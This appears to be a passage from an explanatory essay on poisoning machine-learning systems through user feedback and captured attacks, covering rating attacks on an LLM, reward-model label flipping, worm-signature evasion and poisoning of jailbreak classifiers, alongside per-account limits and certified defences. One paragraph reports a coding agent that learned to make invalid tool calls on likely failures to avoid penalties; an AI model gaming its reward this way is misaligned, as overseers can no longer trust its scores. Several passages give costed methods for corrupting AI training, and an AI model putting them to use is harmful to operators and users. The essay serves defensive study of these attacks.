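For the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. They then asked the model about the same subjects without mentioning a coin, first in multiple-choice questions and then in open ones.

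| False content | Chosen in multiple choice | Produced in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin prompt. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is talking to the genuine server, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data.

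The last column matters most for a real chatbot, because users rarely offer it two answers to choose from. The false facts didn't appear there even when the attacker supplied 40 per cent of 5,000 ratings. With half of 10,000 ratings, they appeared in 16 per cent of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack was easier because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make it more likely, whereas the false facts had to override what the model had learned before. If that is right, feedback is most dangerous where a model already tends to produce harmful output that ratings can reinforce.

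Ordinary ratings weakened the multiple-choice attack very little. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. As with the 250-document backdoor, this is probably because ordinary ratings seldom concern the attacker's subject.

The training method made more difference than Hillel and colleagues suggest. Their main results use KTO, which learns from single ratings. When they switched to DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, they reported false choices in 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open answers. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but both rates are far below 51 per cent. They simulated the feedback and did not test any company's live system, which may have safeguards they couldn't examine.

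Even so, a person could carry out an attack of this size without a script, since 200 ratings at one minute each would take under three and a half hours. If the operator allowed only ten ratings per account into training, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which would cost about $5 at the average American price of a phone verification. A limit protects against the code attack only if it is low and accounts are hard to get. An operator is also unlikely to notice the damage in a test of general ability. Zephyr's score on one such test stayed at around 60 per cent after the attack on the invented animal.

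### Choosing which preference labels to flip

Companies also train language models on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same question. A program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score the preferred answers higher, and the company then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The comparisons may come from paid workers, who can lie about which answer they prefer. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out how few preference labels such a worker would have to reverse in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*.

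They begin with a reward model that adds up a fixed set of features of each answer. For comparison *i*, let φ*ᵢ* be the difference between the two answers' features, and let θ*ᵢ* be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if the second does. Training depends on the labels only through the total

Σ θ*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ*

Two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward model, so an attacker can look for the set that gives the total he wants with the least effort.

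Suppose the only feature is answer length, and the attacker wants longer answers. He could shift the total by 1,000 words by reversing 100 comparisons in which the winning answer was 10 words shorter. He could get the same shift by reversing just 10 comparisons in which the winning answer was 100 words shorter. With a single feature, Kusaka and colleagues' lower bound on the number of reversals is the shift he needs divided by the largest difference available. If that difference is 100 words, the bound is 1,000 / 100 = 10, so no plan can work with fewer reversals.

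Real reward models use thousands of features, and every total has to match. The attacker can get by with fewer labels only if there are many more comparisons than features, because he then has several ways to reach the same totals. A larger data set can therefore reduce the number of labels he needs by giving him more comparisons to choose from. In tests on artificial data, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

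Kusaka and colleagues then took an existing attack that makes models write longer answers by reversing 5 per cent of labels, and used their method to reduce the number of reversals. Across three language models, the attack needed 8 to 13 per cent fewer reversals with 73,907 comparisons and 20 to 30 per cent fewer with 160,800. The method did not reduce the number on the smallest dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

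Even after a 30 per cent saving, the attacker must flip about 5,600 labels, down from 8,040 (5 per cent of 160,800). The smaller attack was also weaker on that data set. For the model with the largest saving, answers grew by 27 per cent instead of 55. The attacker also needs to see the whole labelled data set to choose which labels to flip, while a hired worker would normally see only his own assignments. A company that gave no worker more than a few hundred comparisons would rule out this attack for anyone acting alone.

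### One per cent of users and the "Not interested" button

Feedback can also damage a system that never retrains its main model. De Toni and colleagues studied a proposed kind of video recommender that uses clicks on "Not interested" to adjust a filter. The recommender gives each video a risk score, an estimate of how likely a user is to reject it, and removes videos that score above a cut-off. The cut-off is the same for everybody and strict enough to keep the average share of rejected videos below a target α. The recommender can replace the removed videos with ones that the user has already watched without complaint.

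If *K* of the *Q* users whose clicks set the cut-off are attackers, and they reject a fraction *r* of their recommended videos, the rejection rate that remains for honest users is at most

α − *Kr*/(*Q* + 1)

Suppose the target rejection rate is 0.2 per cent and 40 of 4,000 users are attackers who reject 10 per cent of what they see. Their rejections add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, half the target, so the filter has to hold everyone else's rejection rate to 0.1 per cent. Honest users then see fewer unwanted videos, but the filter achieves this by removing many videos they would have liked.

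De Toni and colleagues simulated such attacks with data from Kuaishou. Attackers who made up 1 per cent of users, or about 40 people, reduced the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20 per cent while rejecting at most 1 per cent of the videos they saw. Quality was measured by nDCG, which is higher when the videos a user wants appear near the top of the list. When the attackers rejected 10 per cent of their videos, up to 80 per cent of the videos honest users saw were repeats.

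That worst case requires the attackers to know the system's hidden risk scores. They reject the videos with the lowest scores, because the filter removes those last and has to become very strict before the complaints stop. Attackers without the scores could reject the most-liked videos instead. When 0.2 per cent of users rejected a tenth of their videos, quality fell by about 10 per cent if they chose by risk score, but by only about 2 per cent if they chose by likes.

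A few attackers can have a large effect because honest users rarely reject videos. If 1 per cent of users reject a tenth of the videos they see, they add 0.1 per cent to the average rejection rate, which is 50 times the ordinary rate on Kuaishou. But they couldn't target one category. Rejecting every video in a category reduced its exposure no more than rejecting the same number of videos at random, because the cut-off depends on how many videos people reject, not on their subjects.

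As a remedy, De Toni and colleagues tested a separate cut-off for each user, based only on that user's clicks. Attackers can then spoil only their own recommendations, which is an extreme form of limiting an outsider's influence. Under the strongest attack, the separate cut-offs eliminated about 99 per cent of the repeats. The evidence comes from simulated attackers and past data, so a live platform might behave differently.

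### Products that learn from their users

Some companies already train quickly on live user feedback. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that the company trains the Tab model on whether users accept its suggestions, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Jain calls the approach unusual because most other companies trained on fixed data sets or used paid labellers.

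In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points and a rejected one loses 0.25. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore encourages suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept some insecure suggestion 10 per cent of the time. If attackers always accept it, they can push its overall acceptance rate above 25 per cent once they make up more than a sixth of the people who see it. That would take an enormous number of accounts for a common suggestion, but might take only a handful for one that appears only with a rarely used library. Cursor's real formula is more complicated, and nobody has published a test of such an attack on it.

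By March 2026, Cursor was also retraining Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it. Each round uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. In a live comparison, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by about 2 per cent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by about 3 per cent.

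Neither account mentions users who give misleading feedback on purpose, though Cursor may have a defence against them that its engineers haven't described there. Jackson and colleagues do discuss how the model can exploit mistakes in its scoring. At first, they discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. The model then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

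They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving. This is a good argument about honest users, whose complaints expose the tricks, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who accepts bad code because he wants the model to write more of it.

Other developers are adopting similar methods. Cognition, which also makes coding tools, says that feedback from real users drives its training runs. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. This system uses a user's acceptance directly as the training reward, without a separate reward model, and counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. An attacker's response therefore affects training as immediately as a programmer's, and the system also records a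 rejection when a user has only stepped away from the keyboard.

### When the crowd means what it says

People who coordinate their feedback may be expressing a legitimate view. De Toni and colleagues cite players who left negative reviews on the game store Steam to protest against a platform's policies, and gig workers who organised through the #DeclineNow movement. They also cite an experiment in which music fans made an underrepresented artist much more visible by reordering their playlists, while controlling as little as 0.01 per cent of the recommender's training data. If operators treat every coordinated group as an attack, they could silence the users with the best reason to complain.

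How much a limit affects such a group depends on what the limit counts. If the mail provider receives 1,000 reports against one newsletter, they could come from 1,000 readers, 40 determined readers, or one person with 1,000 accounts.

| Limit | 1,000 people, one report each | 40 people, 25 reports each | One person, 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 reports about any newsletter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
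| One report per account | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| One report per person | 1,000 | 40 | 1 |

When many readers honestly give the same feedback, a limit on the total discards most of it. A limit per person keeps that feedback, and the provider does not have to decide whether the readers' view is legitimate. However, the provider can usually count only accounts, and one person may hold several.

Even a perfect count of people wouldn't distinguish a protest from a hired crowd. De Toni and colleagues cite prices of $0.80 to $3 for 100 real users who will interact with a chosen social media profile. At the higher price, 2,500 reports would cost $75, while 2,500 American phone verifications would cost $650. Limiting reports per person makes an attacker hire more people, but it doesn't show why those people reported.

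The operator can also check whether a participant is qualified to give feedback. The 4chan users may sincerely have disliked CNN, but app ratings are meant to help other people judge how well the app works. Accepting ratings only from people who have used the app would exclude many of the campaigners, whatever their motives, and still let a customer angry about a bad update give it one star.

A limit per person discards useful data when one honest person has a lot to report. If a security specialist correctly reports 200 fraudulent messages in a day and the provider trains on only ten of them, the filter loses 190 good examples. De Toni and colleagues note that a few people who use "Not interested" heavily in good faith could make their recommender too strict for everyone, much as attackers do. With a separate cut-off for each user, a person's clicks would change only their own feed, so neither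 these people nor users acting together could make the filter stricter for everyone.

The provider can keep the specialist's other 190 reports out of automatic training and still act on them, for example by having staff check the messages and block the frauds. It can treat a mass complaint the same way. If a thousand people report one newsletter, a staff member can read it once and decide what to do, which takes a few minutes however many people complained.

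## Captured attacks as training data

A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine over a network, spreads too fast for staff to examine each captured copy and decide what to do. Researchers and security companies have therefore built systems that automatically collect suspicious traffic, files or requests and train a detector on them.

Attackers write every genuine attack that a learning system captures for training. Honest readers can outvote a spammer who marks his own advertisement as good, but no honest person sends worms, so honest data can't dilute the captured ones. A limit can stop one attacker from supplying most of these examples, but attackers together will still supply all of them.

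### Misleading a worm detector with true labels

Network filters often block a worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm's messages. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) argues that software has to write signatures automatically because attacks may begin soon after a flaw is discovered.

One such program, Polygraph, can look for strings of bytes that occur in every captured copy of a worm and block any message that contains all of them. A worm can disguise most of its code, but to exploit many flaws, it has to include certain strings.

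*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that a worm's author can defeat this method even if every captured copy is labeled correctly. He adds 400 strings that the worm doesn't need, and Polygraph includes them in the signature because they appear in every copy. He then leaves one out of new copies, so they no longer match. When Polygraph captures a new copy, it drops that string from the signature, and he leaves out another. The signature doesn't stop the new copies until Polygraph has captured 400 of them.

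Newsome and colleagues modelled what this delay would cost. In their model, a million computers have the flaw, the defenders monitor 1,000 other addresses, and the worm tries addresses at random. For each copy that reaches a monitored address, about 1,000 reach vulnerable computers. Each copy that Polygraph has to wait for therefore costs about a thousandth of the computers that are still uninfected, and after *s* captures the infected fraction is

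1 − e^(−*s*/1,000)

The worm infects about 5,000 computers, or 0.5 per cent, if Polygraph needs five copies, and 330,000, or 33 per cent, if it needs 400. The model assumes that every new signature reaches every filter instantly, which favours the defenders.

In a simpler version of the attack, the author doesn't have to watch for new signatures. Each copy includes each of the α extra strings with probability *p*. After *s* captures, about α*pˢ* of the strings have appeared in every captured copy, and a new copy matches the signature only if it contains them all. The fraction of new copies that escape is therefore about

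1 − *p*^(α*pˢ*)

With 400 strings and *p* at 0.995, 70 per cent of new copies escape after 100 captures, 15 per cent after 500 and about 1 per cent after 1,000. Each capture rules out some of the irrelevant strings, so more hostile data helps the defenders here, and limiting how many copies Polygraph could learn from would protect the worm.

Having more hostile samples helps the attacker when he can add fakes. Polygraph also has a method that scores strings by how much more often they occur in captured attacks than in ordinary traffic, much as SpamBayes scores words. The attacker can copy strings from one kind of ordinary request into his samples, so that those requests score higher than the worm does. The operator must then either block those requests or let the worm through, and capturing more copies of the worm doesn't help.

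For this to work, the borrowed strings can't be too common in ordinary traffic. Take a worm that borrows ten strings and puts three in each copy, and whose essential strings occur in one ordinary request in 10,000. Each borrowed string can then occur in up to about 8 per cent of ordinary requests, by Newsome and colleagues' formula. If half of the captured samples are fakes that contain all ten strings, the limit rises to 19 per cent, and if nine-tenths are fakes, to 35 per cent. The attacker has to guess how common the strings are, so the fakes give him more room for error. An operator can keep the fakes out by running each sample against a monitored copy of the vulnerable program and discarding any that don't break in, but this is slow.

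The choice of algorithm also matters. Hamsa, a later signature generator, stops adding strings to a signature once it rarely matches ordinary traffic. With the same settings, 70 per cent of copies escaped Polygraph after 100 captures, but only 5 per cent escaped Hamsa. But the slides for Venkataraman and colleagues' paper, *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, present lower bounds on how quickly any generator of this kind can find a correct signature while an attacker works against it.

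Newsome and colleagues recommended more research on systems that monitor the vulnerable program as an attack takes it over. Such a system can identify which parts of the attack message caused the break-in and ignore strings that had no effect, however many copies contain them.

### Files that many companies share

Antivirus companies pool what they capture. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, which runs it through many companies' scanners and shares the results with those companies, so one person's submissions can reach many detectors.

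MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples within a short time, all compiled at the same moment and with code that was 74 to 98 per cent similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but scanners still classified them as the same ransomware.

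MITRE lists the culprit as unknown and cites no published investigation. It doesn't identify a detector that learned anything wrong, so the case is evidence of a flood of altered files but not of successful poisoning. The case still shows why an operator should group similar files before counting them. Allowing one training example per group of near-identical files would have reduced the flood to a single example, while the effect of a limit per account would have depended on how many accounts the sender had.

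In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees had accused the security company Kaspersky Lab of tricking rivals' antivirus programs into treating harmless files as malicious. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller firms that he felt were copying his software, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carried the report. The alleged attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013, according to Dark Reading's *Reuters* (2015).

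Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) describes one of the alleged techniques. Engineers would add bad code to an important file found on most PCs and send it anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' scanners would flag the altered file and, if it closely resembled the original, might start to flag the original too. They could then delete a file that customers needed.

Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false", according to TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). When Reuters asked about emails later that month, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said they might not be genuine and again denied any secret campaign. The accusations rest on claims by anonymous former employees and on disputed emails, so they remain unproven.

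In its response to the first report, Kaspersky Lab agreed that someone had planted misleading files on VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. Antivirus companies met privately in October 2013 to discuss the incidents, and Kaspersky said it was still unclear who was responsible.

### How copied verdicts spread one error

A false verdict does more damage when other companies copy it. Krebs on Security (2015) quotes the Reuters report on an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's scanner had flagged them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies declared the files dangerous.

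Agreement between companies is good evidence that a file is malicious only if they judge it independently. Suppose three companies each wrongly flag one harmless file in a thousand as malicious. If their mistakes are independent, all three will flag about one harmless file in a billion. If two of them copy the third, all three will flag one in a thousand, and anyone who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether the companies copied.

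This matters for machine learning because developers often label training data using antivirus scanners' verdicts. If a developer labels a file malicious when at least ten companies flag it, one false verdict copied by 14 others is enough to put a wrong label in the training set. Even if the first company corrects its mistake, the others may still have the false verdict, and the first company could take their agreement as a reason to restore its own.

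A limit on submissions would hardly have affected this experiment, since it used only ten files. A company that uses others' verdicts needs to know where each came from, so that it can count an original and its copies as one judgement.

### Expanding a jailbreak into many examples

Some defences deliberately multiply the attacks they capture. Companies that offer language models often use a classifier to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, and Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that even leading defences have been broken publicly within hours of release. They proposed that a company look for successful jailbreaks and quickly retrain its classifier on them, instead of trying to build one that never fails.

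The company may have only one example of a new kind of jailbreak. In Peng and colleagues' method, a language model writes more prompts in the same style but with different harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 attempts for each of six kinds of jailbreak, then trained the classifier on them and on ordinary users' prompts.

After training on one example of each kind of jailbreak, the best classifier cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions that it hadn't trained on by a factor of more than 15. It blocked only slightly more ordinary prompts than before.

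Expansion accounted for much of this improvement. Jailbreaks succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average without it, and about 1.3 per cent with the full 1,000 attempts. The researchers ran the test without expansion by repeating the captured jailbreaks until the training set was just as large, so the gain came from variety rather than quantity. A likely reason is that one example doesn't show which of its features matter. If the only known jailbreak of some kind asks about forged passports, a classifier may learn to block questions about passports. Polygraph has the same difficulty when it has too few copies of a worm to tell the essential strings from the rest.

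### Why expansion calls for a tighter limit

Expansion also multiplies an attacker's influence. A pipeline's amplification factor, *k*, is the number of training examples it produces from one submitted input. Suppose the training set holds *T* examples and the operator wants no attacker to supply more than a share *v* of them. That allows each attacker *vT* examples, which he can supply with only

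*vT*/*k*

inputs. The operator therefore has to make the limit on inputs *k* times tighter than it would be without expansion. With 6,000 training examples and a maximum share of 1 per cent, each attacker may supply 60 examples.

| Examples made from each input | Inputs needed to supply 60 examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 60 | 1 |
| 1,000 | A single input supplies 1,000 examples, or 17% of the set |

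Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that about 18 submitted inputs could supply up to 1 per cent of a 6,000-example training set and seriously distort the classifier. They say that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards.

The calculation assumes that the size of the training set is fixed. If the set can grow, rapid response still raises the jailbreaks' share of it, because it expands only the captured jailbreaks and leaves the ordinary prompts as they are. If the pipeline expanded every input equally, someone who supplied one input in a hundred would still supply one training example in a hundred. A new kind of jailbreak may also have only one known example, and then every generated example of that kind depends on one person's text.

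When *k* is large, the only tight enough limit on inputs is to refuse them all. The operator can instead limit how many generated examples come from any one source. With a maximum of 60, the pipeline would make 60 variants of a captured jailbreak instead of 1,000. To enforce this, the pipeline has to record which input each generated example came from. The classifier would probably adapt less well, since Peng and colleagues found that it improved as the number of attempts rose towards 1,000.

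### The case for accepting captured attacks

An operator could avoid all these attacks by never training on captured data, but its defence would soon be out of date. In the worm model, a delay of 400 captures lets the worm infect a third of the vulnerable computers, and a filter that never learned the signature would do nothing to stop it. A jailbreak classifier that never changes gives attackers unlimited time to find a way past it. Operators therefore have to weigh the risk of poisoning against the harm that new attacks do in the meantime. A detector faces the same conflict between adapting and resisting when it forgets old data.

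This is a good argument against refusing to train on captured attacks, but a weaker one against limiting how many are used. Peng and colleagues' classifier improved a lot with the first example of each kind of jailbreak. More examples usually improved the defences they tested, but a company doesn't need hundreds from the same person to start adapting.

The randomised worm attack is an exception, because Polygraph needed hundreds of copies to recover and the worm's author had written them all. Limiting captures by internet address wouldn't have kept Polygraph from getting those copies, since they come from many infected computers, but it wouldn't have restrained the author either. An operator facing such an attack does better to find out which parts of the message cause the break-in than to limit the number of copies.

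Newsome and colleagues also suggest training on malicious examples that don't come from a malicious source. A company could have its staff study a new jailbreak and write the training examples themselves. The captured attack would still alert the company to the new technique, but the attacker would no longer choose the text that the classifier learns from. This takes staff time for each new kind of attack, though not for every captured copy.

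While they do this, the company can block exact copies of the captured jailbreak. A false entry in the blocklist can block only one prompt. But the blocklist doesn't stop anyone who changes the wording, so the company still has to retrain the classifier quickly.

Even a fast and unpoisoned update comes after the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to cases where each failure does little harm, and say it may not be enough on its own where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

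## Limits per contributor and the problem of false accounts

The mail provider can limit one contributor's influence by training on only a few reports from each account, giving each further report from an account less weight, or letting an account's influence grow as its reports prove accurate. Bursztein suggests either a cap or decreasing weights, so that no small group of users or internet addresses can supply a large fraction of the training data. All of these limits apply to each account separately, so how well they work depends on how hard it is for one person to open many accounts.

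### Fixed caps and falling weights

Suppose an attacker wants *R* reports in the training set, each account can supply at most *C*, and an account costs him *P*. He needs *R*/*C* accounts, and they cost him

*PR*/*C*

Without a cap, a spammer who wants 2,500 reports accepted could send them all from one account. If each account is limited to five reports, he needs 500 accounts. At $0.26 each, the average price of an American phone verification, they cost $130.

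The cap should count every report an account submits, including those the filter rejects. Suppose the cap is five reports per account, a spammer needs to get 2,500 reports accepted, and the filter has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. If the cap counts only accepted reports, a script can send about 50 from each account to get five through, so the spammer needs about 500 accounts. If the cap counts all submissions, each account gets an average of half a report through, so the spammer needs about 5,000 accounts.

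The length of time a cap covers matters too. If the provider accepts five reports per account each day, the same 500 accounts can supply 2,500 reports every day until somebody closes them. If they last a month, their $130 price works out to about $4 a day. With a lifetime cap of five, the spammer would have to buy 500 new accounts daily to keep up that rate, but the provider would also stop learning from an honest reader after her fifth report.

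The provider can avoid a sudden cut-off by giving each successive report from an account less weight. It might count each report 80 per cent as much as the one before, or count the *j*-th report as 1/*j* of a report.

| Reports from one account | Total weight, cap of five | Total weight, 80% rule | Total weight, 1/*j* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
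| 200 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |

Under the 80 per cent rule, the total 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the rule works like a cap of five that takes effect gradually. The 1/*j* rule has no maximum, although its total grows very slowly. Both rules give more weight to a script than to an ordinary reader. A script that sends 200 reports from one account gets a total weight of 5.0 under the first rule and 5.9 under the second, while a reader who sends five reports gets 3.4 or 2.3. A fixed cap of five would give each of them a weight of 5.

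### Influence that a rater has to earn

A cap treats a careful reporter and a careless one alike. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm that gives raters more influence as they prove accurate. They designed it for websites that use some people's ratings to predict what another person, the target, will like. The operator chooses *n*, the number of false accounts the system must withstand, and *c*, the total damage it will tolerate from them. Each new rater starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*, and the algorithm, called the influence limiter, then works as follows:

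1. When a rater rates an item, the system works out how far the rating would move its prediction for the target.
2. It shortens the move if necessary, so that even if the rating turns out to be wrong, the extra error won't exceed the rater's allowance.
3. If the target later rates the item, the system calculates how much the rater's move reduced or increased the error of the prediction.
4. It adds any reduction to the rater's allowance and subtracts any increase.

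Suppose the system measures error as the square of the difference between its prediction and the truth, with *c* at 1 and *n* at 100. A new rater's allowance is then 0.01. The system predicts a 50 per cent chance that the target will like a film, and the rater's recommendation would raise this to 100 per cent. If the target disliked the film, that change would increase the error from 0.25 to 1. This increase exceeds the rater's allowance, so the system raises the prediction only to about 51 per cent, which limits the possible increase in error to about 0.01. If the target likes the film, the error falls by about 0.01 and the rater's allowance roughly doubles. After eight correct recommendations in a row for similar films, the rater can move the prediction to 100 per cent.

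A rater can never lose more than his allowance, so the harm he does can exceed the good he has done by at most *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* false accounts can therefore do net damage of at most *c*, however few honest raters there are. He can earn a larger allowance by rating honestly, but this means improving the predictions before he can damage them.

The bound adds up errors over all items, but some errors matter more than others. A spammer could gain influence by reporting hundreds of harmless newsletters correctly, then use it all on one fraudulent message. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their bound limits net damage but doesn't prevent damage to individual items. They also count only the immediate change in a prediction, and leave attacks in which ratings mislead the system about future items for later work.

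A recommender can judge contributors against the target user's own ratings, which a stranger can't fake. A shared spam filter has no single target user, so the mail provider would need labels it trusts, perhaps from staff who check a sample of messages. If the provider judged reports by whether other reports agreed with them, the spammer's accounts could confirm each other and all gain influence.

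The drawback of this protection is that the system partly ignores honest newcomers at first. Resnick and Sami proved that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). In the film example, guarding against 1,000 false accounts instead of 100 means that a newcomer needs only three more correct recommendations to gain full influence, 11 instead of eight.

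They also proved that no other algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. An informed rater's first few ratings look much like lucky guesses, so a system that restrains a random guesser must restrain the informed rater too. The loss keeps growing as *n* grows, so a recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of false accounts would have to discard everything honest raters contribute. Systems therefore need to limit the number of accounts as well as each account's influence.

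*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol that helps users decide whether to deal with one another and limits the damage from each malicious user. Its guarantee covers several groups of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict. But the limit is again per user, so a person with more identities can still do more damage.

### Why one person can pass for many

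Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large system could meet. A computer that receives only messages from strangers can't distinguish two people from one person with two names. To tell them apart, it has to set a task that one person couldn't do alone, such as solving two computing puzzles at once.

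A computing test limits false accounts only to the extent that the people taking it have similar computing power. Suppose the mail provider makes every new account solve a puzzle that an old phone can finish in a minute. A spammer whose server is 50 times as fast can open 50 accounts in that minute. If the provider tests accounts one after another, he can reuse the server and open as many as he likes. Douceur proved that the provider would have to test all accounts at the same time to prevent this, which is impractical when people sign up on different days.

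Asking existing users to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a new account needs three sponsors, a spammer who has obtained three accounts can use them to sponsor any number of others.

Many systems implicitly rely on an outside authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identifies computers by their internet addresses, and so depends on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A change in how computers obtain addresses could weaken the system even if nobody changed its code. Similarly, a mail provider that requires a phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce, although numbers are cheap in many countries.

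According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely. But the authority has to make sure each person gets only one certificate, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and it has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. A bank may do this for its customers, but few people would show a passport to report spam.

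Most operators will have to settle for accounts that are expensive, rather than impossible, to create in bulk, so the protection a cap gives depends on the price of an account. In the formula *PR*/*C*, cutting the cap from five reports to one makes the attack five times as expensive, and so does raising the price of an account from $0.26 to $1.30. Once the cap is one report per account, the operator can raise the attacker's cost per report only by making accounts harder to get.

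### A guarantee that weakens with each contribution

Researchers have also designed training methods with a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples. One of these, differential privacy, was first designed to stop a model from revealing any person's data. It adds randomness to training so that changing one example hardly alters the chance of any result. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) worked out how well this protects against poisoning.

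In a common version, the system calculates how each example would change the model and shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, which limits how much one example can affect a single update. It then adds random noise to the combined update, which hides most of the influence that any one example still has.

A parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If two training sets differ in one example, the probability of any outcome under one set is at most exp(ε) times its probability under the other. An attacker who changes *k* examples can apply this step *k* times, so he can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most

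exp(*k*ε)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without an attack, training has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a filter that blocks a particular newsletter.

| Contributions changed | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 100 | About 22,000 | No useful limit |

The formula also gives the minimum number of contributions an attacker needs. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent means multiplying it by 500, which takes at least ln(500)/0.1, or 63 contributions. The guarantee rules out that increase with fewer contributions but doesn't show that 63 would be enough. Ma and colleagues built attacks on two kinds of differentially private learner and found that the attacks worked with enough poisoned examples, though less well than the theory allows.

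If the spammer sends five reports from each of 500 accounts, *k* is 2,500 and the factor is exp(250), a number with 109 digits. To keep the factor at 2.7 against that many reports, the provider would have to reduce ε to 0.0004. That takes much more noise, which also hides what the filter could learn from honest users' reports.

### A guarantee from models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains a guarantee without adding noise. Its method divides the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding a new example doesn't move any others. The models then vote on how to classify each input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

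Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose a provider divides a million reports among 1,000 models, and 700 of them classify a message as good while 300 classify it as spam. Each vote that switches sides reduces the 400-vote lead by two, so an attacker needs to switch 200 to produce a tie. The message will therefore still be classified as good after 199 poisoned examples, or 200 if the provider counts ties as good. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, because the old example and the new one may belong to different parts.

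The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model, though he would often need more. But each model learns from only a small part of the data, so splitting the data into more parts can make the models worse. In Levine and Feizi's tests on handwritten digits, the answers for at least half of the test images could withstand more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs, the number was nine. If the attacker could change only labels, each model could also learn from all the images without their labels, and the number for CIFAR-10 rose to more than 300 changed labels.

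Voting can also restore the value of clean data as a defence against backdoors. When a developer trains one model on all the data, about 250 poisoned documents may be enough to plant a trigger, however much clean text surrounds them. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), a voting system tolerates a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to *N*/*n*, where *N* is the size of the training set and *n* is the number of examples one good model needs. Doubling the data lets the developer train twice as many models, so the attacker has to corrupt about twice as many. If the paper's conjecture is true, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor.

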